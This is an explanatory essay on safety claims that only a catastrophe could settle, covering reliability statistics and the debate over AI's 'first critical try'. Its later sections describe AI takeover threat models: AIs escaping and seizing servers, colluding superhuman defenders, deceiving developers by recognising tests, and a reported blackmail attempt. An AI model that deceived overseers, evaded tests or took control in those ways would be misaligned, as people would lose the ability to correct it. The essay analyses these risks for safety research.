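# Safety claims whose decisive outcome would be the catastrophe itself

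## What these claims say and why no outcome settles them in time

A safety claim is a statement that a system, used in a stated way, will not cause a certain harm, or will cause it only very rarely. Engineers make such claims about bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and regulators rely on them when deciding what to approve. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now make them about systems that might help someone build a weapon, or might pursue goals their developers didn't intend and escape human control. Most safety claims are eventually tested in use. A car maker that is wrong about its brakes learns this from crashes, then recalls the cars and fixes the brakes.

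Only a catastrophe could show that a claim such as "this system will not cause catastrophic harm" is false, and any number of years without one would still not fully show that it is true. People have to decide whether to build and use the system before they know the outcome, so they rely on other evidence.

The decisive outcome of a claim is the event that would settle whether the claim is true. For the brakes, it is whether cars stop. For a claim about catastrophe, it is the catastrophe or its permanent absence. A decisive outcome can fail to help the people who need it because it comes only once, because it comes too late, or because nobody can undo it. Any of these can happen without the others:

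- A forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on a couple's wedding day. The day arrives on schedule and a wet afternoon does no lasting harm, but it comes only once, and one afternoon, wet or dry, cannot show whether 30% was the right number.
- A manufacturer promises that its house paint will last 25 years. Thousands of houses wear the paint and any owner can repaint, but the answer comes 25 years after the purchase.
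- Someone resets a phone, believing that the photographs are stored elsewhere. The same reset happens on many phones every day and the result is plain within minutes, but if the belief was wrong the photographs are gone.

Large engineering projects often combine the first two problems. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg observed that jet engine makers build a full-scale prototype and fix its problems, but that a full-scale trial of something like the Aswan Dam isn't feasible. He added that even if someone built one, the structure may serve for a century, and it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before starting the next.

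The worst outcomes that people fear from AI have all three defects. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that human attitudes to danger come from trial and error with disasters that have happened many times, such as car accidents, epidemics and earthquakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) applies this to AI: after an existential catastrophe, humanity could not learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place. This is why some people argue that the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt at something whose failure would prevent any further attempt, has to succeed. At least one AI developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers only outcomes that are "instantaneous or irremediable", so it focuses on the risks the developer could learn least from.

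Irreversibility is hard to observe even after the event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a failure to recover by some arbitrary date does not show that a loss is permanent. Anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain why the realistic routes to recovery will stay closed. A catastrophe would therefore refute the claim of "no catastrophe" outright, but might leave the claim of "no permanent catastrophe" in dispute for a long time.

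### Why a catastrophe refutes and a quiet period does not confirm

Part of this problem is an asymmetry on which the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science. Experience can never verify a universal statement, but a single genuine counter-instance refutes it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). One black swan, for example, refutes "all swans are white" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). "This system will never cause a catastrophe" has the same logical form, because it is a statement about every future occasion on which the system runs.

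Popper wanted scientists to look for counter-instances by repeatedly and honestly trying to prove their own theories wrong. This does no harm when the counter-instance is a black swan, which only refutes the zoologist's theory that all swans are white. But the counter-instance to a claim that a system won't cause a catastrophe is the catastrophe itself, so an engineer who found it this way would have caused it.

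Such claims are falsifiable in Popper's sense, so they are neither empty nor unscientific. Weinberg called questions like these "trans-scientific", meaning that they are questions of fact, phrased in the language of science, that science cannot answer. A letter to the journal that published him, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, replied that he had mixed together questions that science can never answer and questions that it cannot answer yet. That seems right, and the distinction matters here because if researchers found a way to read an AI system's goals directly and reliably, they could settle some claims about catastrophe without one occurring.

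### Absolute, probabilistic, time-limited and conditional claims

How much the evidence can settle depends on the exact wording of the claim. The absolute version is "this system will never cause a catastrophe". One catastrophe would refute it, but no finite record can confirm it, so only proof could make it certain. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks proof cannot do this. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his argument, which compares permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine. On this account, such control would require the most complex software ever written to be free of bugs for a hundred years or more, while formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) approaches certainty without reaching it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) also argues that formal verification is practically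 impossible for AI agents, systems that act with some independence. It calls for a weaker standard, "ε-safe", named after the letter mathematicians use for a small quantity.

Both arguments count against the guarantee, but neither shows that the catastrophe will happen, since a system that nobody can vouch for may still never do harm. Some researchers take the present lack of proofs as a reason to look for them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts that AI safety is not currently verifiable and calls for more work on designs that would make it verifiable.

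A probabilistic claim puts a number on the risk. Weinberg's example was a catastrophic reactor accident with a calculated chance of about one in ten million per reactor per year. He wrote that checking this figure directly would require building something like 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years, a total of ten million reactor-years, in which the calculation predicts one accident. A record long enough to support such a claim is therefore impractical to collect. An accident would refute the absolute version of the claim outright, but it would only be evidence against the probabilistic one. If an accident happened in the first thousand reactor-years, the figure could still be correct, but the chance of an accident that early would have been about one in ten thousand, and most people would sensibly conclude that the calculation was wrong.

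Unlike the other claims, "There will be no catastrophe in the next twelve months" has a time limit, so it can be settled when the twelve months end. But confirmation comes after the decision it should have informed, and it does not cover any later period.

Safety claims often combine a time limit with a probability by using a hazard rate, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe for a world that has so far escaped one. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, shows how hazards add up. Twelve months at 0.01 each make a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the chance of a catastrophe during those months is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Someone who believes in that hazard still expects a year without catastrophe with a probability of 89%. Someone who believes there is no hazard expects the same outcome with more confidence, so a year without catastrophe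 does little to settle their disagreement.

The conditional version has the form "if these safeguards are in place, the risk is low". Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has written that existential risk from misaligned AI could fall to 7%, given political will for international coordination and large investment in safety. Such a claim can be tested only while its condition holds, so if governments never coordinate, no outcome is evidence for or against it. After a disaster, its defenders can answer that the condition was not met.

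Many safety claims depend on an unstated condition. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is correct. An estimate of one in ten million therefore means one in ten million if nobody has made a mistake.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also warns that a conditional probability can move in the opposite direction from the total risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of a permanent one is 2%, so a fifth of catastrophes would be permanent. A new safeguard that works better against recoverable catastrophes cuts these figures to 3% and 1%. Both risks are now lower, but a third of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent. Anyone who tracked only the chance of recovery after a catastrophe would think things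 had got worse.

### What one safe year is worth

Suppose one engineer puts a system's yearly risk of catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 10%. If a year passes without a catastrophe, how far should that move a bystander towards the lower figure?

If the risk is 1%, a safe year had a probability of 0.99. If it is 10%, a safe year had a probability of 0.90. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.1. This is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the observation is if one hypothesis is true than if the other is. Its use follows from Bayes' rule, which the University of Dundee's *5.6 Updating odds* gives in this form:

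posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are what the bystander thought before the observation, and the posterior odds are what the bystander should think after it. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A bystander who began at even odds between the two engineers now has odds of 1.1 to 1, so the probability of the lower figure rises from 50% to about 52%.

Ten safe years raise the ratio to the tenth power, which gives about 2.6 and puts the bystander's probability at 72%. Statisticians often weigh evidence on the scale in *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), which describes a ratio between 1 and 3 as "not worth more than a bare mention". By comparison, the positive doping test in the University of Dundee's *5.9 Doping posterior odds* has a ratio of 19, which would take about 31 safe years to match. Even after that positive test, the athlete has a 28% chance of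 having doped, because only 2% of athletes in the example dope.

A catastrophe in a given year is ten times as likely with an annual risk of 10% as with one of 1%, so a single catastrophe shifts the odds tenfold towards the higher estimate. It takes about 24 years without a catastrophe to shift the odds tenfold towards the lower one.

The calculation gives the safe years too much weight in one respect, because it treats the risk as constant. AI developers replace their systems every few months, and a year without catastrophe under an old system is weaker evidence about a new one. For extinction, the record may be even weaker evidence. *existential risk*, a text on the forum LessWrong, argues that people alive to look back will always find a past without extinction, whatever the risk was. If so, the likelihood ratio for a year without extinction is 1, and the clean record provides no evidence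 about the risk. How to reason from one's own survival is contested, and the worry is much weaker for disasters that leave most people alive to record them.

By contrast, developers can test the claim "this change makes training 20% faster" before they decide whether to keep the change, and they can repeat the test as often as they are willing to pay for it. Training is the process by which developers produce an AI model from data. A run that used to take 100 hours should now take about 83, so the team makes the change, starts the run and checks the time four days later. If identical runs usually differ by about 3 hours, a time of 83 hours is several million times more probable if the claim is true than if the change did nothing. If the claim is wrong, the team has lost only four days of computing, and it removes the change and tries something else.

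### Proxy outcomes and the judgement they need

When people cannot observe a decisive outcome in time, they use a proxy outcome, an observable result that serves as evidence about the decisive one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Researchers cannot safely put an advanced system where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does. They measure other things instead, such as its honesty in tests, and then have to judge how far the results bear on whether it would do serious harm.

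Interpreting a safety test requires a judgement about how often dangerous models would pass it, and that judgement can largely determine how much a pass is worth as evidence. Suppose a model passes a test for honesty that 99% of safe models would pass. If a dangerous model would pass only 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 20 and the test is valuable. If a dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, perhaps because it recognises the test, the ratio is 1.04 and the test is nearly worthless. Measuring the pass rate of dangerous models directly would require a supply of them, and these are the systems the test is meant to keep out of use.

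Doctors can use blood pressure as a proxy for stroke risk, without waiting for a stroke, because they have followed many patients and recorded both. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there are no recorded outcomes to compare with a proxy. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* makes the same point about loss of control over AI, arguing that it is very difficult to identify which observable features of a system indicate catastrophic risk, or how frequent the catastrophe would be.

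Researchers who get good results on proxies tend to acknowledge that they are proxies. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), which tests AI systems as researchers on ten known faults in model behaviour, calls its evaluations "only proxies for deployment misalignment". A LessWrong essay, *all technical alignment plans are steps in the dark*, argues that every technical plan for aligning superhuman AI, theoretical or experimental, works on a proxy version of the problem and depends on the solution carrying over to the real one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic. In *can we safely automate alignment research*, he compares much of alignment research to biology or physics, where experiments give rich feedback, though he grants that someone still has to notice when one measurement captures the real target better than another.

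Proxies for safety can also become less reliable as people use them, whereas blood-pressure readings don't become less accurate because doctors rely on them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* warns that using a stand-in for a real measure of safety is likely, in the long run, to produce agents that are better at hiding their intentions.

The proxy evidence in use takes several forms. A failure-free record is a period of testing or use in which the failure of interest has not occurred. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the chance of an accident from a model of how initiating events and component failures combine. A precursor is an event or condition in a sequence that could end in the accident, and a near miss is a precursor event in which the remaining safeguards, or chance, prevented the accident. Expert judgement is also used as evidence. For AI, the evidence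 also includes experiments on models and incidents that deployed systems have caused.

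## The argument that the first critical try must succeed

Every proxy for a catastrophe comes from a system that has not caused one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, thinks this gap is the main reason to expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. He made the argument in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The argument runs as follows:

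1. Someone will eventually run an AI system that could kill or permanently overpower humanity if it tried.
2. If such a system tries, it will succeed, and nobody will get to correct the mistake.
3. Whatever keeps the system from trying must therefore already work when the system first gains the ability.
4. Developers can have tested it only on systems that lacked the ability, because running a system that has it is the critical try.
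5. Systems with the ability differ from systems without it in ways that matter, so methods that worked in testing will probably fail.

Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system include one that can build something smarter than itself on computers it has hacked. He thinks stopping short of that level wouldn't help for long, because other developers would reach it within a few years.

He wrote that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he isn't asking for proof or perfection. He also thinks that people would solve the problem within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries. He illustrates this with the history of neural networks. For decades, researchers mostly built them with sigmoid functions, which work badly in networks with many layers, before they found that a much simpler function, max(x, 0), works better. Those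 researchers didn't have to get this right the first time, but he expects developers to be using the alignment equivalent of sigmoids on the critical try.

Most of the dispute is about the last step. Yudkowsky's main reason for it is that some problems appear only in capable systems. For example, an AI that behaves well to deceive its developers has to understand that they are watching. He reasons that if researchers know nothing else about when this problem appears, they should guess that about half of the problems first appear after it. Developers could try to produce these later problems early, under safe conditions. For this to be enough, they would have to foresee all of the dangerous ones, create them, and find solutions that still work when the problems arise in real systems.

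### Viking 1 and Mars Observer

Yudkowsky compares AI to spacecraft because engineers can't reach either one once a mistake shows. NASA built the Viking 1 Mars lander to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had spent six years on the surface, engineers sent an update to better manage its degrading battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Updates can fix many mistakes, but not one that disables the update system. Developers who plan to retrain or shut down a misbehaving AI depend on a similar mechanism, which a mistake could also disable.

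NASA launched Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the flight, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the probe brought its engine back into use. NASA had earlier probes to learn from and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but tests on Earth couldn't reproduce eleven months of slow leakage in zero gravity. *Irretrievability* argues that AI developers are in a much worse position because they understand the inner workings of their systems far less than NASA understood valves and fuel.

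Yudkowsky chose both cases because they ended in failure. But Viking 1 also reached Mars and worked there for six years, and its landing had to succeed on the first try. Carlsmith uses the moon landing to make the same point, that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, generally by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough. The comparison with space probes also understates the difficulty of AI, because an AI might recognise that engineers are testing it and have a reason to mislead them.

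### When many tries do not help

Repeated attempts help only if people can see which ones failed. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the usual engineering process, in which people try a design, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. He expects humanity to survive if this process works for alignment, so he wants researchers to concentrate on the cases where it doesn't. A sudden jump in ability or a deceptive AI could make the process fail, but he thinks more ordinary problems could too.

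Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to give answers people rate highly, corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they overlook. Similarly, an executive who pays software developers to reduce the number of error messages will get programs that fail silently. Organisations have always hidden problems, and he argues that humanity survived this because it was hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century means.

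Tests can miss a danger even when nobody is hiding it, because people don't know what to look for. In one example, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, confirms that it works and publishes the plans without asking whether the design could be turned into a bomb. More tests of the generator wouldn't have prompted them to ask. Leaded petrol did make engines run more smoothly, but a test that revealed its harm would have had to run for decades on a large scale, and its widespread use became that test.

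As one reader objected, this treats feedback as either working or broken, when it can be better or worse. Researchers can sometimes turn an untestable problem into a testable one, and a field that worked only on the untestable problems would miss those chances. But Wentworth's examples show that slow and gradual progress in AI wouldn't by itself make trial and error work.

### Three claims that people confuse

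Arguments about the first critical try often run together three claims:

- The critical try must succeed.
- People can learn nothing about alignment from failures that come before it.
- People cannot learn enough from lower-stakes cases to make success likely.

Carlsmith shows that needing the critical try to succeed does not by itself make failure likely. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try at not drinking poison, and couldn't learn from a failure, but has no reason to worry because poison is so unlikely. Likewise, the impossibility of learning from an existential catastrophe does not show that AI is likely to cause one. A reader made a related point about the fall of France in 1940, another of Yudkowsky's examples. Germany had only one chance to invade, just as France had only one chance to defend itself, and Germany's plan worked.

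Yudkowsky holds that people can't learn enough before the first critical try, and his conclusion depends on that claim. But his 2022 list grants that they can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, and *Irretrievability* accepts that Mars Observer would have failed sooner without the lessons of earlier probes.

### When AI could take over

Carlsmith ties the critical try to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Until an AI has this advantage, people are safe because an attempt would fail, but afterwards they are safe only if the AI chooses not to try.

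A single AI might gain this advantage by copying and improving itself faster than anyone could respond. If power stays widely spread and defences keep improving, perhaps no single AI ever will, and Carlsmith thinks people should aim for this. But people might need superhuman AIs to defend them against a superhuman AI hacker. The defenders and the hacker could then take over together, even if none of them could do it alone. Developers might prevent this by keeping the AIs from communicating privately, though he doubts that this would stop highly superintelligent systems.

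AIs might not even need to cooperate to take control from people. One could escape and seize servers in one country while another did the same elsewhere, neither knowing of the other, until people had lost control to them collectively. This is more likely if the attempts come close together, perhaps because a war gives many AIs the same opportunity or because one visible attempt prompts others. If they come months apart, people have time to deal with one before the next begins.

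The first critical try may happen without anyone recognising it, and Carlsmith notes that others may follow. If each of a hundred critical tries had an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the tries continue without limit, the risk of each one has to fall quickly for the chance of surviving them all to stay above zero. If the chances of failure are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n tries is 1/(n + 1), which shrinks towards zero. If the chances of failure are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of survival never falls below one half. Success on the first critical try is therefore enough only if it helps to make the later ones much safer.

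### How far lessons carry over

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky's 2022 list, *AGI Ruin*, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that the critical try must succeed, and that AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. But he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures first. He argues that they can study deception before it becomes dangerous. Some now do so by building models with deliberate flaws. If they solve deception, they can also study the problems it would have hidden. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, added that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give researchers some chances to catch them and improve their methods.

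Yudkowsky's defenders reply that the question is whether people will learn enough, and showing that they will learn something doesn't answer it.

The two sides disagree about how reliably a method that works on weaker systems will work on stronger ones. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers are 95% sure a method works on every system they can safely test. If a method that does has a 90% chance of also working on a system that could take over, the overall chance of success is about 86%. If it has a 20% chance, the overall figure is 19%, and further testing that raised the 95% to 99% would raise the overall figure only to about 20%.

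Christiano expects lessons to carry over fairly well because developers keep training systems that gradually become more intelligent, so no single leap has to be large. He compares this to breeding humans for friendliness. He thinks the trait would probably hold across the present range of human behaviour and break down only at a level of ability far beyond it.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) of the AI company Mechanize also see no sharp line between a "before" and an "after". Their example of something in between is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, when people can still notice problems and correct them. They point out that OpenAI's language models became much more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong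 and fixed it.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI's situation changes even if its intelligence grows smoothly, because a small gain in intelligence can give it much more opportunity. Nobody can find out whether a person is safe to trust with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a thief would wait for the billion. The improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5 comes entirely from systems that couldn't take over, so it shows that trial and error works on such systems, but not whether the results would hold for systems that could. The billion-dollar example explains how a test can mislead without establishing how often this happens. Employers often promote people from small budgets to large ones, and few of those people steal the money.

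Even if lessons carry over well, someone has to learn them. Christiano thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but has a smaller effect on the scientific one.

### What a failed takeover would teach

A failed takeover attempt by an AI would give people some of the evidence they lack, and Carlsmith lists such attempts among the things they could learn from. But the AI would have to try when it couldn't win, perhaps because it misjudged its chances or expected its developers to replace it soon. *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply to Barnett and colleagues, suggests that AIs may not try unless they know they can escape or take over.

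As with the test for honesty, the strength of a period without attempts as evidence of safety depends on how often a dangerous system would also make no attempt. If friendly AIs never make an attempt and 60% of hostile ones would make a premature one, seeing no attempt favors friendliness by a likelihood ratio of 2.5. If only 5% of hostile ones would, the ratio is 1.05.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post asked whether his argument also applies to the AI, since a takeover would be the AI's first critical try. It does, and an AI could fail. But it would only have to make fewer serious mistakes than the people opposing it, and its defeat might not stop a later AI from trying.

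People would also have to respond well. If developers just trained the behaviour away, they might get an AI that hid it better, as Wentworth fears. In 2019 Christiano gave humanity even odds of responding well to a new problem with very large stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence.

### Whether predictions of doom are untestable too

Barnett and colleagues criticize *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current training methods will produce AIs with alien goals, which will kill everyone in pursuing them. The critics agree that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable. But they say that a theory about what these methods produce should make testable predictions about existing systems, and that this theory makes none.

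The book's online appendix offers evidence, including an AI model that attempted blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". The critics answer that humans behave badly in similar ways, so these examples fit a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour from chatbots, because developers trained them to appear friendly. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office wants to poison everyone. The critics wrote in November 2025, before the more serious AI incidents of 2026.

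When the essay by Barnett and colleagues appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that they accepted only empirical evidence. A stronger reply is that the charge of being untestable applies equally to the optimists. A pessimist who thinks that AIs will turn on people only when they can win and an optimist who thinks that they never will both expect today's chatbots to be mostly friendly, so that friendliness is almost no evidence for one view over the other. The pessimists did make testable predictions in disputes with other opponents, such as people who thought that human-level AI was impossible in their lifetimes.

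This is a reason to consider the pessimists' claim meaningful, but not to be highly confident in it. Someone who is nearly certain of an outcome that no earlier observation could contradict needs a very good argument, whether they expect catastrophe or safety. Christiano shares many of Yudkowsky's fears, but finds Yudkowsky's reasoning about how AI training generalises too loose to support near-certainty of catastrophe.

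### Whether preventing small failures makes things worse

People can learn from small failures only if they happen. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present an argument that preventing them could be a mistake. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a friend for chalk to improve her grip. The friend should refuse, because the chalk would only help her climb higher before she falls.

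The version for AI has four premises. The first is that a serious safety failure, defined as one directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, will certainly happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the world can be expected to be. The third is that safety measures delay the first failure, so AI will be more powerful when it happens. The fourth is that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people shouldn't make AI safer. The argument is presented as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant is asked to say which premise is false.

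An optimist might deny that failure is certain, because safety could improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that destruction doesn't. Even if defensive AI were evenly matched with the threat, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse could allow a disaster. They make similar objections to plans for limiting the damage, but concede that some measures could both prevent disasters and make them less severe, as handles fixed to a rock face can both prevent a climber's fall and soften it.

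Another reply is that a worse first failure might teach people more. The answer given is that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. That answer is weak because someone who learns from a fall doesn't repeat the same climb.

They also discuss an example that weakens their case against safety measures. A terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but is plainly right, because 2,000 more people live. So delaying the first failure makes things worse overall only if an early failure would have prevented the later ones or made them less severe. A low fall prevents the climber from falling from higher up, because it ends her climb. An AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would prevent later disasters or make them less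 severe only if developers then stopped, or built their later systems more safely. The case against safety measures therefore depends on the same assumption as the hopeful view of the first critical try, that people will learn enough from smaller failures to avoid the largest one.

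## Records of operation without a failure

The simplest evidence that a system won't fail is that it hasn't failed yet. A failure-free record can't show that the risk is zero, but it can rule out high risks, and a longer record can rule out lower ones too.

Suppose a surgeon performs a new operation n times and every patient survives. If each patient has the same chance p of dying, independently of the others, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians ask how high p could be before the record became surprising, and they usually count a chance below 5% as surprising. The highest value of p that passes satisfies

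(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* After 300 surgical operations without a death, for example, the upper bound on the death rate is 1%. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

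The bound means that if the death rate were above 1%, fewer than one in twenty such surgeons would have had no deaths. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%, because that probability would depend on what the surgeon knew beforehand. At a death rate of exactly 1%, an average of three of the next 300 patients would die.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2009) turns this requirement into a failure rate in *Software Verification and System Assurance*. A type with 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, flies about ten million hours in total. If engineers find 100 possible failures that could each destroy the aircraft, each must happen less often than about once in a billion hours.

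By the rule of three, it takes 3 billion failure-free hours to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one per billion hours. A single unit running continuously would need about 340,000 years. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reports the same figure of 3 billion hours from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year. At roughly two hours a flight, they would need almost 40 years to accumulate that many hours, even if every aircraft carried the same equipment and nobody modified it.

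Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among software engineers. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so engineers testing one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and test budgets rarely cover more than ten.

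Engineers can try to save time by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For other programs in the experiment, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each further bug takes longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

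Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that rarely receive input. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the whole test takes 16 days. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its testing this way.

### An even chance of another clean run

The other 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asks what someone should expect from a program after watching it run without failure. Let λ be its unknown failure rate per hour, so that its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). Suppose an assessor knows nothing about λ and gives every value equal weight, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value by e^(−λt₀), because high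 failure rates make a clean record less likely. The weights add up to one if they are t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours is the average of e^(−λt) under these weights:

∫ t₀e^(−λt₀) e^(−λt) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t)

The integral runs over all values of λ from zero upwards and equals one half when t equals t₀. After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is therefore only one half, and the chance of another million is about 0.1%. For an even chance of running a billion hours without a failure, a system must first have been observed to run a billion hours without one.

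Littlewood and Strigini admit that this prior is unrealistic because it gives as much weight to absurdly high failure rates as to low ones. Anyone who has seen the program work for even a day would consider the high rates less likely. They therefore also consider an assessor with a more favourable opinion, who wants a 50% chance that the program will run for a million hours without failure after only a thousand hours of failure-free testing. In their example, the assessor has to start with a 46% chance before the test, so the test adds only four percentage points.

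### What other evidence adds

An assessor could use the developer's history to estimate the chance that a new product meets the required standard. If all n earlier products built with the same development method met the standard, and the assessor began with no opinion of the method, that chance is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, or about 92%. In practice, hardly anyone knows whether ten earlier products met a one-in-a-billion standard, or how closely they resembled the new one.

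Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining such a history with a failure-free test helps, but not dramatically. If a product that misses the standard fails once in 100,000 hours, it would pass a 1,000-hour test 99% of the time, so passing would leave the 92% almost unchanged. If it fails once in 1,000 hours, it would pass only 37% of the time, and passing would raise the 92% to about 97%. Testing is therefore better at exposing bad systems than at distinguishing good systems from extremely good ones.

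Backup programs also help less than they would if their failures were independent, because different programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. With independent failures, three programs that each fail once in a thousand runs would all fail together once in a billion. Mathematical proofs can contain errors too, and they apply to a formal description of the system, which may not match the real one.

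In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini stood by this argument but denied having set a fixed numerical limit, as many readers thought they had. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, so engineers had to worry more about whether the simulation was realistic and whether they could trust the software that checked the results. The requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed at the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

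They said that, if they rewrote the paper, they would put more weight on how confident people can be in a claim, including the claim that a program is perfect. Software doesn't wear out, so a program without faults never fails. Good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, but it is weak evidence of how often a faulty program would fail. Rushby applies this to aircraft that pair a complex control system with a simple monitor. Engineers can multiply the control system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If these are one in 10,000 and one in 100, the chance of both failing is at most one in a million. Multiplying the failure rates of the two systems would be invalid, because both might fail in the same situation.

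### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, but an assessor can usually justify only part of one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, gives the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in a thousand. Many priors fit that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains that this caution makes sense because engineers see only operation without failure before a catastrophe, and any sensible method will make them more confident as that record grows.

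*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an early paper on the method, considers an expert with a single belief of this kind. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 10,000 demands. In the worst case, the program always fails if the expert is wrong. The overall chance of failure on the next demand is then about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the expert is wrong.

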